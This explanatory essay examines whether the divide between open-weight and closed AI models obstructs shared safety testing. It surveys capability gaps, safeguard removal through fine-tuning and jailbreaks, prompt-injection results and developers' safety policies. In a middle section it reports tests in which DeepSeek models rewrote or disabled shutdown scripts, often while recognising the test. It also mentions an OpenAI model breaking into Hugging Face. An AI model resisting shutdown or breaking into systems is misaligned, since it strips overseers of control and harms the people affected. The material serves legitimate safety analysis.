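# Fragmentation between commercial and open-source AI ecosystems as an obstacle to shared safety standards

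## Open models, closed models and shared safety standards

Some AI developers keep their models on their own servers and sell access to them. Others publish their models as files that anyone can download, run, change and pass on. Some governments and researchers want all developers to run the same safety tests, and one claim in AI governance is that this division keeps such tests from spreading. Whether that is right depends partly on which developers are in each group, and partly on how capable and widely used the downloadable models are.

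### Terms

The most important thing a developer publishes or withholds is the model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that are enough to run it. There are often hundreds of billions of them. Only the developer and the hosts it chooses have the weights of a closed model. Everyone else has hosted access, which means they use the model on someone else's servers through an app or a programming interface. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, though the developer may keep other things private.

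Open-source AI is a narrower category than open-weight AI, though most of what people call open-source is only open-weight. The Open Source Initiative's 2024 definition requires that people be free to use, study, modify and share the system, and that the developer supply the code and enough information about the training data for others to re-create the system. Hardly any well-known model qualifies. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, counted 16 notable open releases in September 2026 and found that none came with the required data information, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla campaigns for open models, so it had little motive to undercount those that qualify.

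Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. Developers train some into the weights, mainly by teaching the model to decline certain requests. The host adds others, such as filters that screen questions and answers, account monitoring, and bans. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute points out that the host's safeguards depend on control over access, which the developer gives up by publishing the weights. The institute adds that anyone who has the weights can often reverse the safeguard training easily. For one recent Chinese model, the House Homeland Security Committee of the US Congress puts the cost of reversing this training at a few thousand dollars of computing.

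A safety evaluation tests what harm a model could do or help with, and how well its safeguards hold. AISI, for example, gives models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write), and reports the average success rate. This is a benchmark, which consists of a set of tasks, a procedure and a score, but no pass mark. A shared safety standard would add a pass mark, and different developers would have to accept both the method and the pass mark so that their results could be compared. A certificate is a statement, usually from an outside assessor, that a particular product met a standard. A law is a binding rule of a state and can make a standard compulsory, but plenty of standards in other industries work without legal force.

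Without a common testing method, published results are hard to compare. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, completed three of 13 simulated attacks at least once, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports both figures but notes that the tests were not identical. GPT-6 Astra is probably well ahead, but these results don't show by how much.

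### Commercial developers on both sides

A model can be both commercial and open-source. It is commercial if someone means to earn money with it, and open if the developer publishes certain things on certain terms. The same company often does both.

OpenAI keeps its best models closed and sells access to them. In August 2025 it also published the weights of its gpt-oss models under Apache 2.0, as AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* notes. This permissive licence allows almost any use if the user keeps the notices. OpenAI had published GPT-2 before closing GPT-3, so the release was a return to an earlier practice. Meta has moved the other way, from the open-weight Llama models to the closed Muse Spark, as RedMonk observes in a survey summarised in @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*.

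By late 2025, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company Alibaba had the most downloaded family of open models in the world, Qwen. But it did not release the weights of Qwen3-Max, the largest Qwen model at the time, according to Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models*. @IT reports that for the later Qwen 3.8-Max generation, Alibaba released a version with 27 billion parameters under Apache 2.0 and the flagship, with 2.4 trillion, under a licence that limits commercial use.

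A consortium of Swiss public institutions released the language model Apertus in September 2025 with its weights, training data and code, making it one of the few fully open language models released since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

A closed commercial product can be built on an open-weight model, which complicates the distinction between open and closed models. Anysphere, the American company behind the programming tool Cursor, further trained Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and sold the result as its own proprietary model, Composer 2. Composer 2 is called a derivative, a model made from another by further training, merging or compression, and Anysphere is called a downstream developer, someone who builds on another developer's model. SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026, and Cursor has since told Congress that it will explore phasing out Chinese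 models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

These cases show that the division between open and closed models runs between individual releases, sometimes within one company or even one product. Common safety rules would probably be harder to agree on if it ran between two camps of developers with different aims and cultures. A company that publishes some models and withholds others already has to decide how to test both. However, Anysphere trained Kimi K2.5 further for use in Cursor, so earlier test results for Kimi K2.5 may not apply to the modified model.

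### How far open-weight models trail

Most recent estimates put the best open-weight models three to seven months behind the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each leading open-weight model's score on a scale maintained by the testing firm Artificial Analysis and found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached that score. AISI used a similar method for hacking ability, matching open-weight models with earlier closed ones that performed similarly. The research group Epoch AI maintains separate indices for general capability and cybersecurity. It reports the average gap in general capability since January 2026, and Barry reports the gap for GLM-5.3 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

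| Estimate | Date | What it measures | Open-weight model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | Average of the leaders | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cyber ability | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro (best overall) | 93 days |
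| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability | Amazon Ergo (best American) | 177 days |

Part of the spread comes from the end date each source uses. Raschka counts up to the present, so the gap grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model. Counted this way, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November, when Moonshot published its weights, and 93 days behind on 3 December, although its score had not changed. AISI counts the time between one release and another.

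The measured gap also depends on the length of the task. AISI's longer test, a simulated break-in to a corporate network, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older, but on the short tasks it matched models only four months older. AISI treats the longer test as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests and because a model that stalls may lack hacking skill or may just be bad at sustaining a long plan. Estimates can also differ for the same ability in the same model. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology put GLM-5.3 about four months behind on cybersecurity, according to The Straits Times, while Barry estimated six to seven months.

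*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models trailed closed ones by four to six months on benchmarks with public data and by eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to tests they can read. According to the newsletter Interconnects, the leading Chinese laboratories probably focus slightly more on benchmarks than the closed American ones do, though their models are still strong. If so, estimates based on public benchmarks somewhat understate how far open-weight models lag.

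All of these figures also exclude models that no one outside a laboratory can use, so the closed developers' real lead is larger by an unknown amount. The figures also describe open-weight models running on large servers; Kimi K3's weights, for example, take up about 1.56 terabytes. The best open model that fits on a single server scored ten points below the top of the Artificial Analysis index, and the best for a single graphics processor scored 23 points below, which Tom's Hardware notes is a bigger drop than the headline gap.

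Open-weight models do not appear to be catching up with closed models in general ability. The average lag among the estimates listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page was around three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. In hacking, AISI's measurements show the lag narrowing from between six and ten months through most of 2025 to between four and seven. AISI warned in July that open-weight models might not repeat the jump that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made in April. In September, Anthropic reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on software flaws in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos. A single test by a competitor is weak evidence of parity, but it suggests that open-weight developers did not take long to make a similar jump.

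Current estimates put open models months, rather than years, behind closed ones, and for a safety standard this matters more than whether the gap is three months or seven. A standard that covered only closed models would govern a dangerous ability for a few months before people could download an open model with the same ability.

### How much people use them

In August 2026, 60% of the token requests that American users sent through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published the figure in a November report, and *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) sets out its limits. The committees think it could drastically understate the use of Chinese models, since OpenRouter has no record of companies running models on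 their own machines. But the figure is also biased in the other direction, because it leaves out customers who buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and people who use a routing service tend to shop around. The 60% therefore does not measure open-weight models' share of all American AI use.

By other measures, closed models have a much larger share. Tom's Hardware cites a Linux Foundation count in which their providers took 96% of spending on models through OpenRouter between May and September 2025, before much of the growth in Chinese models. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports Mozilla's finding that 73% of large enterprises had adopted closed AI and 57% open models, so at least 30% must use both. It also says that open models led on OpenRouter in tokens but not in the number of requests, so they seem to be used for larger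 jobs.

Price explains much of this. According to Uren's account of the committees' report, American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. AISI also estimates that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long simulated attack costs about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI did not run the open-weight models on their developers' own services, so the actual costs may have differed. Airbnb also told the committees that it valued the freedom to adapt an open-weight model. Open-weight models are therefore used by more than hobbyists, but they have not so far replaced closed ones.

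### The argument

The case for treating this division as an obstacle to shared safety standards has four steps.

1. Models that anyone can download and models that people reach only through a host need different safety tests.
2. Licences, model hubs (sites such as Hugging Face that host models for download) and public authorities each reach only part of the field.
3. While capable models stay outside a standard, other developers have less reason to comply with it.
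4. So the adoption of shared testing stalls.

The claim that open and closed models need different tests is too broad. AISI ran the same hacking tasks on open-weight and closed models and compared the scores directly, so tests of capability need not differ. Safeguards are harder to test the same way. A tester can examine a hosted model as customers use it, with the host's filters in place, but a tester of a downloadable model has to account for people who will remove the safeguards. Even for safeguards, the claim would be wrong if evaluators could write one procedure that covered both kinds of model and gave results a regulator could compare. It would also be much weaker if hosted safeguards turned out to be about as easy to defeat as those of downloaded models.

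A shared safety standard does not have to reach every model, though gaps in reach are easy to find. The Open Source Definition forbids licences that restrict what people use the software for. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the voluntary American testing framework reviews certain closed models and no open ones. The House Homeland Security Committee adds that people can download a model once, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. However, Understanding AI needed only 13 entries to cover the most significant open-weight developers in December 2025. If a single source of pressure, whether a law, a hub's conditions or the demands of large buyers, influenced those developers and the few leading closed ones, the thousands of small derivatives beyond its reach would matter much less.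 Evidence of such pressure would count against the second step of the argument.

The argument depends most on its third step, which concerns incentives. Testing takes time, and a failed test may stop a release. If a rival's downloadable model already gives the same dangerous help, holding back one's own model protects the public less, because the marginal risk (what a release adds to the risk from existing models and tools) is smaller. A gap of a few months and a price difference of up to thirtyfold make this pressure on developers plausible, but they do not show that developers give in to it. The closed providers' large share of revenue suggests that they still sell something customers cannot get elsewhere, which would let them tolerate some delay. The claim would be stronger if developers dropped a test and gave a rival's release as the reason. It would be weaker if they kept to burdensome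 tests while capable rivals ignored them, and there are hints of this among both open and closed developers. According to The Straits Times, Z.ai held GLM-5.3 back for two weeks for additional safety testing, and Anthropic has restricted access to Mythos. Neither company was following a shared standard, so these cases show little more than a willingness to delay or limit a release.

The conclusion can be wrong even if everything before it is true. Shared testing may be spreading despite the division, or it may have stalled for some other reason. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all release their best models in the same way, so if they have not agreed on a common test and pass condition among themselves, open-weight models can hardly be the main obstacle. The strongest open-weight models are also mostly Chinese and the strongest closed ones American, so distrust between the two countries could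 produce the same pattern even if openness had no effect. American companies that publish weights, such as Amazon and Nvidia, and Chinese models released without them, such as Qwen3-Max, could help separate the two explanations.

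## What a safety test must cover when a model can be downloaded

Testing a model through an app measures the weights together with everything the host has added to them. Someone who downloads the model gets only part of this, so the test result applies to the download only to the extent that the weights produced the model's good behaviour.

### What goes with a download

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) describes the safeguards that a developer gives up by publishing weights. Its 22 authors come from universities, companies, nonprofits and AISI. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026), written on behalf of the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai, covers much the same ground. The table below combines the two accounts.

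| Part of a hosted system | What it does | Does it go with a download? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hold what the model has learned | Yes |
| Gaps in the training data | Keep the model ignorant of some dangerous subjects | Yes, but a user can supply the missing material |
| Trained-in refusals | Make the model decline harmful requests | Yes, but a user can remove them |
| The host's instructions | Set rules for every conversation | No, though users can write their own |
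| Filters | Block harmful questions and answers | Only if the developer publishes them and the user runs them |
| Content labels | Mark text or images as AI-generated | Only if the user leaves them in place |
| Monitoring | Reveals patterns of misuse | No |
| Identity checks and account bans | Keep out known abusers | No |
| Updates | Correct flaws found after release | Only if the user installs them |
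| Withdrawal | Ends access to a dangerous model | No |

Casper and colleagues think that enough further training will undo the safeguards trained into any model, so a developer can at best make them harder to remove. Few developers did even this in late 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025) recorded no tamper-resistant safeguards for the published weights of xAI's Grok 1, Z.ai's GLM-4.6 or Alibaba's Qwen3 family.

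Removing dangerous material from the data before training seems to give protection that lasts longer. The model never learns the subject, so an attacker has to teach it instead of just unlocking knowledge the model already has. Casper and colleagues report that this has worked fairly well for knowledge related to biological weapons. It does much less for general habits such as refusing harmful requests, and nobody knows whether it could work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need nearly the same knowledge. It also fails when the user supplies the missing information. In one experiment they cite, a model trained without material on biological threats could still answer questions about them when given a textbook or paper containing the answer.

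Safeguards can also weaken without an attack. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that further training on ordinary, harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. A company that adapts an open-weight model to its own business, as Anysphere did with Kimi K2.5, may therefore make the model less safe without meaning to.

### Why results do not carry over

If a provider's filter stops a harmful request before the model answers, the tester learns that the service is safe in that case but not what the model would have done. How much this matters varies greatly between tests. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that do office work, found that providers' filters had ended only ten of 13,500 runs. It reported every model's safety score with and without those runs, and no model changed rank. With so few blocked runs, the scores mostly reflect the models themselves. A test that asked for help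 with weapons would probably set off the filters far more often.

Conversely, a test of bare weights can make a hosted service look worse than it is. In autumn 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study*, CAISI ran weights on its own machines rather than using the developers' services. It used publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. The DeepSeek models gave detailed answers to harmful requests in 95 to 100% of tests, compared with 5 to 12% for the American models.

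This fairly describes what someone who downloads DeepSeek's models would get, but DeepSeek's own app may have done better. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the weights of GPT-5 and Opus 4, so CAISI presumably tested those two through hosted access, with any filters in place. Such filters could explain part of the gap. However, the American group also included gpt-oss, which has no host filters when run locally. If CAISI put gpt-oss through the same jailbreak test, refusals learned in training must account for much of the difference.

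Even without filters or tampering, the same weights can behave differently from one host to another. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) describes a comparison in which Artificial Analysis gave gpt-oss-120b, the larger gpt-oss model, the same mathematics exam 32 times on each of several hosting services. The scores varied widely between services. The exam did not test safety, but if the choice of host can change how well a model does mathematics, it could plausibly also change how reliably the model refuses. A safety result for gpt-oss-120b is therefore incomplete without the name of the host.

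A test also has to assume the abilities of the most skilled people likely to try removing the model's safeguards. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, who never change the weights, from skilled developers, professional teams and well-funded groups with resources close to those of a model developer. Most people who download a model are ordinary users, but if a professional team removes the safeguards and publishes the result, ordinary users can download that version.

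That reasoning is weaker for the largest models. Tse and colleagues point out that running or retraining them takes expensive hardware, so the risk comes mainly from well-funded groups. Few people can run a model the size of Kimi K3 at home, though they could rent access from a host that had removed its safeguards. Tse and colleagues also cite evidence that the difference in dangerous ability between a model with its safeguards intact and one with them removed grows as models get larger. If that continues, tests of hosted systems will reveal less and less about what a downloaded model could do.

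### No recall

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. If someone had found a comparable flaw in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and stopped distributing the old one, but existing copies would have kept working.

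A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot rely on monitoring to catch what its safety test missed, as a developer that hosts its model can. The test therefore has to cover both the flaws present at release and whatever people will be able to do with the model later, with better training methods and better tools to connect it to. No test can fully do this. Casper and colleagues note that fairly simple additions have raised models well above their advertised abilities, and that researchers understand this effect poorly for open-weight models.

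A released model file stays the same, which helps testers. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of weaknesses in AI testing, notes that evaluators can tie a result to an exact version of an open-weight model and publish a procedure that others can repeat. A hosted service may change between tests, and outsiders may not notice. Li Xiaojian, chief executive of the Chinese testing company Fangcun AI, says in Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety* that limited access to the inner workings of closed systems holds back independent researchers, and that open weights give them more to examine. Claims about an open-weight model are therefore much easier to check after release, although the model is harder to test adequately beforehand.

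### Estimating the worst case

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to test how dangerous the model could become if an attacker modified it. It trained gpt-oss-120b further to make it as capable as possible at hacking and at tasks related to biological and chemical weapons. It then measured whether the modified model reached "High", the level of ability at which OpenAI's own policy calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI reports in the model card that its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the model did not reach High in either area.

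OpenAI also asked whether the release would add much to what people could already download. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model scored nearly as well without modification as the modified gpt-oss. By this measure, the release added little biological risk, but only because other developers had already released models about as capable.

An attacker is unlikely to have had better training methods than OpenAI in 2025, so if OpenAI could not push the model to High, few others could have. OpenAI also assumed that refusals and filters would not survive, so the result does not depend on them. But the result is an estimate for one date, and training methods have improved since. It also rests on OpenAI's own threshold and the judgement of its own advisers.

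METR (2025), an independent evaluator, reviewed OpenAI's method for testing whether hostile training could raise the model to High capability. OpenAI gave METR and other reviewers an early draft of its paper on the experiments, with preliminary results. The review covered two of the three risk categories that OpenAI's policy tracks. METR did not assess the model's overall abilities or whether OpenAI should publish the weights. The review was narrow, but it gave outsiders a chance to object to the method before OpenAI relied on it.

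Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported running this kind of test before release. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the American research institution RAND, argues that most evaluation practices come from testing closed models and miss risks specific to open weights. It proposes four criteria, PE1 to PE4, for what it calls proportional evaluation, and reviews how developers evaluated 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four criteria, and most met none.

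These results are poor, but RAND published the criteria in May 2026, after the last of the 37 releases, so no developer could have been working towards them. The review shows that developers had not arrived at such practices on their own, but it cannot show whether they would follow a standard. Casper also co-wrote both papers, so the findings on which they agree are not fully independent. Developers may also have run tests that they never published, which the review would probably have missed.

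The numbers are probably low partly because researchers haven't agreed on how to run the test. Casper and colleagues report that researchers measure an attacker's effort in different units, such as training data, training steps or computing power, and that small changes to the attack can change the outcome. Safeguards that hold against one kind of modification can fail against another, and testing every kind is impractical. Two developers could both report that their models resist tampering even if one tested for an afternoon and the other for a month. Casper and colleagues worry that this gives developers a reason to add superficial safeguards that happen to pass the test they chose.

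All of this makes open-weight results hard to compare even with one another. Some of the difficulty that the first step of the argument attributes to the division between open and closed models exists because one kind of test is still immature.

### DeepSeek and the shutdown script

In November 2026 Concordia AI published an evaluation of the August version of DeepSeek's V4 Pro, an open-weight model that DeepSeek also offers as a hosted service. The evaluation is unusually useful here because it tested the model with and without additional guardrails. DeepSeek commissioned and paid for it, but according to Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), the fee did not depend on the results and DeepSeek could not review, revise or veto them.

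In one part of the evaluation, the model was working on a computer that held a script for shutting it down. The model rewrote the script to avoid being shut down in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them. The weights were the same, so the difference came from the guardrails, which a download does not include. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes them as filters on the provider's side.

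The 12% gives a reasonable idea of the guarded service and the 40% of the download, but a reader who saw only one figure would badly misjudge the other version. Nobody had to attack the model to produce the higher figure. Most discussion of open weights concerns people who remove safeguards on purpose, but here an honest user who downloaded V4 Pro and added nothing would have had the less safe version.

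The result is also in tension with Concordia's own framework from the same month. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse, but they say they will add it if such evidence appears. The shutdown result from the DeepSeek evaluation, which shares three authors with the framework, looks like a first piece of that evidence.

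This is not strong evidence, though. Concordia often found signs that V4 Pro recognised this kind of test, and it advises caution in interpreting the results. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, or it may treat the shutdown script as part of a puzzle to solve, so the bias could go either way. The 40% is also a share of the cases Concordia counted as relevant, in situations built to encourage this behaviour, so it doesn't estimate how often this would happen in normal use.

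The 40% is not a worst case either. Concordia tested the model through a programming interface and could see only its inputs and outputs. It did not retrain the model as OpenAI had done with gpt-oss. It did try adaptive jailbreaks, in which the attacker keeps changing the prompt in response to the model's output. These lowered V4 Pro's safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area of risk. Guardrails raised the scores under attack by 18 to 47 points, with the largest gain in biology. Someone with the weights could skip the jailbreaks and alter the model directly.

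Concordia found that V4 Pro's raw abilities were less dangerous than those of the best open-weight and closed models in all five areas it tested, and that the August version was much safer than the April one. But *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) reports Concordia's warning that the improvement depends on safeguards that skilled attackers can get around. If so, the August version is clearly safer when people use the model as released, but much less of an improvement against people who mean harm.

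### The objection from system safety

Engineers in other fields have learned to treat safety as a property of a whole system, and some AI researchers think that testing a model's weights alone is a mistake because harm depends just as much on what surrounds the model. In Hall's *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hanna Foerster, a doctoral researcher in computer science at Cambridge, says that much of the danger lies in the harness, the software that turns a model into an agent that can act on its own. A model that can open files and run code can do far more damage than one that only answers questions. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, a co-author of Casper's, argues in the same article that evaluators should look at an agent's permissions and at whether it works in a sandbox, an isolated environment where its mistakes cannot spread.

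A safeguard's effect can depend on the harness in which the model runs. *CoSec* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work in shared online communities, tested DeepSeek 4.1 Flash in two harnesses, OpenClaw and Hermes, using 208 scenarios. When the same instruction to protect private information was added to both, the violation rate fell from about 83% to 59% in OpenClaw but stayed at 96% in Hermes. The weights and the safeguard were identical, so a tester who tried only one harness would have judged the safeguard either fairly useful or worthless, depending on which one they chose.

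Fangcun AI's tests of the same family of models show that a single instruction can have a large effect. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, when warned of a coming shutdown, disabled the software meant to shut it down in 39% of tests. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced that to 2%. Fangcun took no money from DeepSeek and used the public interface. The model often seemed to detect that it was being tested, as V4 Pro did in Concordia's evaluation. The two evaluations used different models and different tests, so their results can't show that an instruction works better than Concordia's guardrails. But anyone who runs a downloaded model can easily add an instruction, so the figure for bare weights may greatly overstate the danger for a careful user.

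The objection is right about accidents. A hospital that installs an open-weight model needs to know how it behaves with the hospital's own instructions, tools and permissions, and the developer's test of the weights cannot show this. Dong Yinpeng, Fangcun's chief scientist, told Global Times that harm can arise at any point during an agent's task, and that models need outside monitoring while they run as well as good training. The developer of an open-weight model cannot provide that monitoring, so whoever deploys the model has to.

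The objection is much weaker for deliberate misuse, because a person who wants to do harm chooses the system. They will leave out the filters, grant every permission and pick whichever harness works best. For misuse, then, the tester needs to know the most that anyone could get out of the weights, and a test like OpenAI's comes closer to measuring that than a test of any particular deployment. System safety is a good reason to test deployed systems as well as the weights.

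Businesses that use a closed model through an API also put it into their own harnesses, with permissions that the developer never sees. Tse and colleagues note that providers have only a narrow view of what their customers build, and that some hosts let customers train closed models further, which can override the safeguards. A closed model that customers can train further needs some of the tests that people usually associate with open weights.

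### What a comparable result would report

*EvalSafetyGap* recommends that evaluators report separately on a model's access conditions, how robustly it behaves, and how well its developer has documented it. Otherwise, a single score can fail to distinguish an unsafe model from one that is merely easier to examine. Together with the tests above, this recommendation suggests that a safety report should give a separate result for each condition in which people might use the model.

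| Condition | Open-weight model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| With the host's safeguards | A result for each major host | A result for the developer's service |
| Without the host's safeguards | Anyone can test this | Outsiders need the developer's help |
| After determined modification | Needed before release | Needed if customers can train the model further, or if someone might steal the weights |
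| Inside an agent | Depends on the harness, permissions and instructions | Depends on the same things |

Concordia's shutdown test gives results for the first two conditions, OpenAI's work on gpt-oss gives one result for the third, and CoSec varies the fourth. None of them covers all four, and each covers different risks, so a reader cannot combine them into a profile of any one model.

With each result, the evaluator would have to give the exact version of the model, the host and the date. The evaluator would also have to count the runs that a filter ended, as *DEPUTYBENCH* does, and report how much money, data and computing power went into modifying the model and how often the model seemed to recognise the test. Refusals of legitimate requests should be recorded too, since a system that refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Such refusals can also hinder the response to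 an attack. Hall reports that when an experimental OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, the site's staff used a Chinese open-weight model to investigate because commercial American models would not analyse some of the malicious code.

Parts of such a report already exist for both kinds of model. In December 2026 the safety company Gray Swan launched a public tracker that tests open and closed models on the same 17 benchmarks. In one of them, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers hide malicious instructions in material that the model reads. Within 15 attempts, they succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, says that a company planning to host an open-weight model itself wants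 to know how well the model behaves by default. The tracker helps answer that question, but it does not show what either model could do after someone modified it.

The first step of the argument is partly right. Open-weight models need a test for modification that many closed models don't need, and that test has no agreed procedure yet. But the other tests can be the same for both kinds of model, provided that evaluators say which condition they tested. One procedure with separate results could cover both.

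A pass mark is harder to agree on than a test method. Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because more people can misuse it and nobody can take it back. Under their proposal, two models could get the same score on the same test and only the closed one would pass. Developers of open models could therefore accept the test method and still object to the pass mark. Z.ai helped write the paper, although it publishes open-weight models and a lower limit would restrict its own releases. DeepSeek has accepted part of this reasoning in its December 2026 policy, under which approval for hosted use does not count as approval to publish the weights.

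## Whether openness explains the differences in safety testing

RAND's review found that developers of open-weight models rarely do the testing needed before an irreversible release. But these developers also differ from OpenAI and Anthropic in ways other than openness. Many are Chinese, most have less money and somewhat weaker models, and they are subject to different laws. If one of these differences explains the weak testing, persuading developers to keep their weights private would not improve it.

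There are also several kinds of evidence. A developer can test thoroughly and publish nothing, or publish a good policy and ignore it, and a model can do badly in outside tests even if its developer tested it extensively.

### Written policies

Companies use frontier safety policies to set out which dangerous abilities they will test for and what they will do if they find them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve policies that existed in December 2025, which came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Nvidia, Cohere, Magic, Naver and G42. METR did not record which of these companies publish weights, but all except Anthropic and Magic have done so for at least one language model. Most keep their best models closed, though Meta and Nvidia were publishing their main models at the time.

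METR looked for nine elements in each company's policy, including thresholds for dangerous abilities, conditions for halting a release, and a commitment to draw out a model's full ability when testing it. Meta's and Anthropic's policies had all nine, while xAI's had six and Nvidia's five. So publishing weights did not stop Meta from writing a complete policy. But METR only compared documents, and a company can include all nine elements in vague terms or fail to act on them.

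By then 20 companies had signed the commitments made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, which included publishing such a policy, but eight had not yet published one. Most of the eight, including Z.ai and Mistral, are best known for open-weight models. This is some evidence that openness and weak commitments go together, but nationality could also be a factor, since none of the twelve published policies came from a Chinese company.

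In September 2026 six companies pledged to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Nvidia signed alongside OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), so developers of open and closed models can accept the same commitment. President Trump unveiled the pledge, so it is not surprising that all six companies are American.

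### Grades for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) rates nine companies on the same scale. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts then graded each company in six areas. The risk assessment grade covers tests for dangerous abilities, outside testing, and rewards for people who report flaws. The table adds whether each company's best models were open at the time.

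| Company | Owner's country | Best models in mid-2026 | Overall grade | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | Closed | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | US | Closed | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | US | Closed | C | C+ |
| Meta | US | Closed | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | China | Open | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | Closed | D− | F |
| xAI | US | Closed | F | D− |
| DeepSeek | China | Open | F | F |
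| Mistral | France | Some open, some closed | F | F |

All five American-owned companies did better on risk assessment than the other four, so nationality fits the grades perfectly. Openness fits almost as well. The clearest exception is Alibaba, which got an F even though it had kept the weights of its top Qwen models private since late 2025, according to *Qwen3.7-Max Challenges Google for Third Place*. Company size explains little, since Alibaba is far larger than Z.ai but their overall scores were 0.87 and 0.88 on a scale that runs to 4.3. Mistral, the only company from the European Union, came last, so strict law doesn't guarantee good grades either.

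Nine companies are too few to separate these causes, and the grades are partly subjective because each expert chose how to weigh the indicators. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey, so the experts had less information about them. Two indicators also reward companies for engaging with the survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. But only one indicator, on protecting safeguards from further training, directly concerns a weakness of open weights. An open developer could therefore get a good grade, though none did.

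### What Chinese developers publish

In October 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that nine leading Chinese companies had published safety results for only 31 of the 857 models they had released since 2021, or 3.6%. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that results for nine of the 31 were available at or before launch.

According to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), SemiAnalysis searched model cards (documents that describe models), release notes and technical reports for a figure or substantive finding on subjects such as harmful output, jailbreaks, privacy or dangerous abilities. It did not count general statements that a company had tested a model or trained it to be safe. It also did not apply a flagship's result to other versions, so a company that tested one large model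 and also released ten smaller versions would score one in eleven.

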